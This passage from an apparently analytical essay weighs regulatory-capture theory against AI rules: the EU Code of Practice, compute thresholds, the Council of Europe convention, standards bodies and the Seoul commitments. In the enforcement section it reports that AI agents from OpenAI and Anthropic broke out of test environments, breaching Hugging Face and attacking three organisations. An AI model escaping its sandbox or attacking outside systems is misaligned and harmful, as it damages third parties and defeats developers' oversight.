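The developers had their own workshops with the experts writing the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave them better access than civil society had. In a change that fits the complaint, the list of systemic risks that developers must assess shrank from six in the first draft to four in the final Code: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination and the use of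 AI to automate AI research are no longer on the compulsory list, though developers must still look for other serious risks. The removal of automated research is striking because Dario Amodei included it a year later among the four dangers that an American agency should test for.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show that it complies in some other way. Signatories have less paperwork, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer that must obey the Act anyway has good reason to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that the developer wanted the rules.

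About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was on that first list, according to TechInformed. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

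Several small European firms signed the Code, and the loudest objections came from two of the richest companies in the world. If established developers had shaped the Code to keep newcomers out, small firms should have been the main objectors. The safety chapter does not apply to most small firms anyway, because it covers only models with systemic risk.

The American government took the producers' side even though most of them had accepted the Code. Bertuzzi reports that the government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

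### The first test of enforcement

For a year after the duties took effect, the Commission could not punish a developer for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For OpenAI, 3 per cent would be about $1.5 billion, more than 300 times what it would spend on American federal lobbying in a year at its mid-2026 rate.

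The first cases concern AI agents that broke out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

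The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the inquiry became public, lawyers were already disputing how far the Act reached, because the escapes happened during testing. Officials may argue that the companies' failure was in risk assessment, which the Act does require. The exemption is most obviously useful to universities and small laboratories, but it could also protect two of the richest developers. That protection would give them a strong reason to oppose amending the exemption, though it would be capture only if they had sought it.

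A large fine would be hard to reconcile with Stigler's central claim, since the companies would be fined under a rule they had tried to soften. It is easier to reconcile with Peltzman's model, because European politicians lose little support by fining American companies. Those politicians would be hurt mainly if the American government retaliated.

### Whom a compute threshold catches

Legislators use computing power because it is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to the size of the developer or the danger of the model. The two existing thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the lower threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million, while reaching the higher one costs $140 million. Compliance costs of $5 million would add 36 per cent to the smaller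 bill and under 4 per cent to the larger one. These percentages overstate the burden, because staff and failed experiments make the real cost of a model much higher, but a low threshold clearly matters more to a small company.

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that an efficient developer can stay below even the higher threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

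The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations. The figures include the training that follows the first, most expensive stage, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving that training out.

Four invented developers show what this means for the choice of threshold.

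| Developer | Operations in training | Capability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with ordinary methods | 3 × 10^26 | High | Yes | Yes |
| Leader with efficient methods | 6 × 10^25 | High | No | Yes |
| Follower | 2 × 10^25 | Medium | No | Yes |
| Startup | 3 × 10^24 | Low | No | No |

California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which exempts the efficient leader's model even though it is as capable as its rival's. Europe's threshold of 10^25 covers both leaders' models, but also the follower's. Anthropic's disclosure therefore matters much less in Europe, where a model trained with half of 10^26 operations is still five times over the threshold.

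Since June, Anthropic has asked for American rules to use a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

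David Sacks sees the lower threshold as a threat to startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he said that 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of what leading models need, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later implies that some leading models are within a factor of ten of the threshold, which undercuts his comparison.

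Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about who would bear the compliance costs. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's models, which counts against the view that Anthropic wants only to burden its large rivals. It could also cover a trailing developer for which the same duties are far more expensive. A revenue condition can separate the two cases. California reserves the strictest duties in its law for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law with such a condition could use the 10^25 threshold without covering most startups. If a developer supported the low threshold but opposed the revenue condition, Sacks would have much better evidence for his view than he has now.

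Other measures would shift the burden differently. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 机器之心 gives an example from Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability, while its o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A lower loss is supposed to indicate a stronger model, so a limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on the index.

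The disclosure also weakens the case for controlling AI through chips. As backslashN notes, many proposals for an international agreement rely on inspectors finding every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The less computing power such a model needs, the more clusters inspectors have to find. For the same reason, a few chip-producing governments would find it harder to enforce a licence that kept newcomers out.

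### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. An early draft from January 2023 covered AI systems developed and used by either public bodies or private companies. The American government wanted companies left out.

The United States took part in the treaty negotiations as an observer, so it had no vote. It still had influence because most of the leading developers are American, and a treaty without their government would not reach them. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* describes the resulting stalemate in early 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. They wanted it to cover companies only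 where a government opted in. The EU proposed covering companies unless a government opted out.

The final text of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to apply it to their own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from all other companies, but they can do so either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes this as letting states "pick and choose". The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal treatment of public and private bodies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

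This is the clearest case of dilution among the four, but the evidence that companies caused it is incomplete. SIIA, a software and information industry trade association, joined two other technology groups in urging Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, to oppose binding duties for companies. They argued that the United States should not hand regulatory authority to an unelected European body. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had sent a letter taking the opposite position. But both letters came in the last stage of the talks, and *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), a report by the news site Euractiv, had already described in June 2023 an American-led push to exclude companies from the treaty. The trade groups' letter therefore cannot have created the American position. Companies may have lobbied privately before then, or officials may have doubted that the Senate would ratify a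 treaty that imposed new duties on American business.

Civil society groups had less chance to argue back because the negotiators moved the drafting into a group that excluded them. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites reporting that the American government had proposed this. In this case, Vaubel's fear that governments collude out of public view looks justified.

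Governments also gained from the dilution of the convention, because it left out their own national security work. The European Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* links this aim to exemptions for defence and law enforcement as well. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor called the weakened text a missed opportunity. The economic theory of regulation adds little here, because officials don't need lobbyists to make them exempt their own agencies.

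The concession has won signatures but little else so far. The United States and Britain signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed the following February. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing. China did not take part in the drafting and cannot join until the convention takes effect and the members invite it.

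Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The convention therefore adds little to what companies in the EU already have to do. American developers have no obligations under it unless the United States ratifies it, which it has not done, although European negotiators weakened the convention to keep the United States in.

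### Standards committees

Two committees write most of the formal international standards for AI. One belongs jointly to the worldwide bodies ISO and IEC, and the other, JTC 21, to the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. National standards organisations vote on the texts, but volunteers draft them, and their employers usually pay for their time.

Once the European Commission accepts a standard written for the AI Act, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The choice of tests in a standard can therefore matter as much as anything in the Act. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, and the Code of Practice plays a similar role for general-purpose models.

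Staff time is a larger expense than fees for those who take part. Suppose following one working group takes a specialist one day a week. JTC 21 has five working groups, so following all of them would occupy one person full time, for perhaps three years. At $200,000 a year that comes to $600,000, which is trivial for Microsoft, but a startup with ten employees would give up a tenth of its staff. Small firms and consumers are what Olson called a latent group, so few are likely to send anyone.

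Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), in *Bias baked in*, found that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent represented civil society. This supports the prediction that industry will be strong in technical committees, although a count of seats doesn't measure influence. Consultancies and developers also have different interests. Consultancies sell compliance advice, so they may gain from a complicated standard that a developer would rather keep simple.

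The EU tries to correct the imbalance by helping to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standards work. These organisations can attend and comment but have no vote. The American government similarly supported county farm associations, but the farmers' organisation grew strong enough to manage without that support.

It is hard to say whether any of this changed the standards, because ISO's working drafts and most of the comments on them are not public. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, requires organisations to set policies, assess risks and keep records, but it does not limit what a model may do. Large companies with compliance departments can adapt to such requirements more easily than small ones. But standards for managing quality and information security have the same form, so ISO/IEC 42001 could have taken it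 without any influence from the AI industry.

Most of the standards that the Commission had asked the European committee to write by April 2025 were not ready in time. The Commission later gave the missing standards as a main reason for proposing to postpone the rules on high-risk uses. Companies that wanted more time benefited from the delay, whether or not their employees on the committee had contributed to it. The committee may also have been slow because the work was new and very technical, and the experts had to agree on it by consensus.

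### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies made promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. The companies included the main American developers, Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu, and Samsung. Each promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a framework setting out which risks from its models would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits, which the companies chose themselves.

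The companies that signed in Seoul mostly kept their promise to publish safety policies, which was easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, ten of which had signed in Seoul. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published a full version in August 2025. The companies were less consistent in keeping their promise to be open about their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a report on its safety. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking its promise.

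The promise to stop is the most important and the hardest to verify, because each company decides where the limit lies and whether a model has reached it. Competition also gives companies a reason to weaken that promise, which is the free-rider problem that Olson described. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

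If the companies signed to avoid a law, they failed. The European Code of Practice and California's law both came afterwards, and both require the leading developers to write safety frameworks much like the ones they had promised. Because these rules were modelled on the early signatories' existing practice, a developer that already had a framework could comply more cheaply than one that had to start from nothing. This advantage is small because the duties apply only to companies that can afford very large training runs.

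### The four outcomes compared

| Rule | Main change before adoption | Who gained most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Negotiators limited the strictest duties to the largest models | European and open-weight developers below the threshold | A cost that large developers opposed and bear, after some dilution |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments got to choose how to treat companies | American developers and security agencies | Dilution |
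| Technical standards | Mostly unknown, apart from delay | Companies that wanted the high-risk rules later | Delay, with too little evidence to judge the content |
| Seoul commitments | Unknown, because there are no public drafts | Companies that already had safety frameworks | A cheap promise that later laws made binding |

The theory was most accurate about the convention, since it predicts that an agreement that needs many parties' consent will be weak. The government that obtained the weakest terms had no vote to block the agreement, but it got those terms by threatening not to join.

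The theory's prediction about entry control failed, since none of the four rules restricts entry much. The strongest evidence against it comes from Europe, which could have shut newcomers out of its huge market without anyone else's consent but instead exempted them from the strictest duties. Peltzman's version of the theory can explain this in hindsight, since Europe's own developers were mostly newcomers. By that reasoning, the United States is the most likely to adopt a barrier to entry, because its politicians have an interest in protecting established market leaders, but it has not adopted one at the federal level.

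Europe's rules also show that opposition from concentrated interests can fail. Public alarm after ChatGPT gave members of the European Parliament a reason to act, which fits Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics better than Stigler's theory.

Influence on AI standards and the Seoul commitments is hard to measure because researchers lack the drafts. If ISO and CEN-CENELEC published each comment on a draft and named the commenter's employer, researchers could measure companies' influence on the standards, as they have for the Basel Committee.
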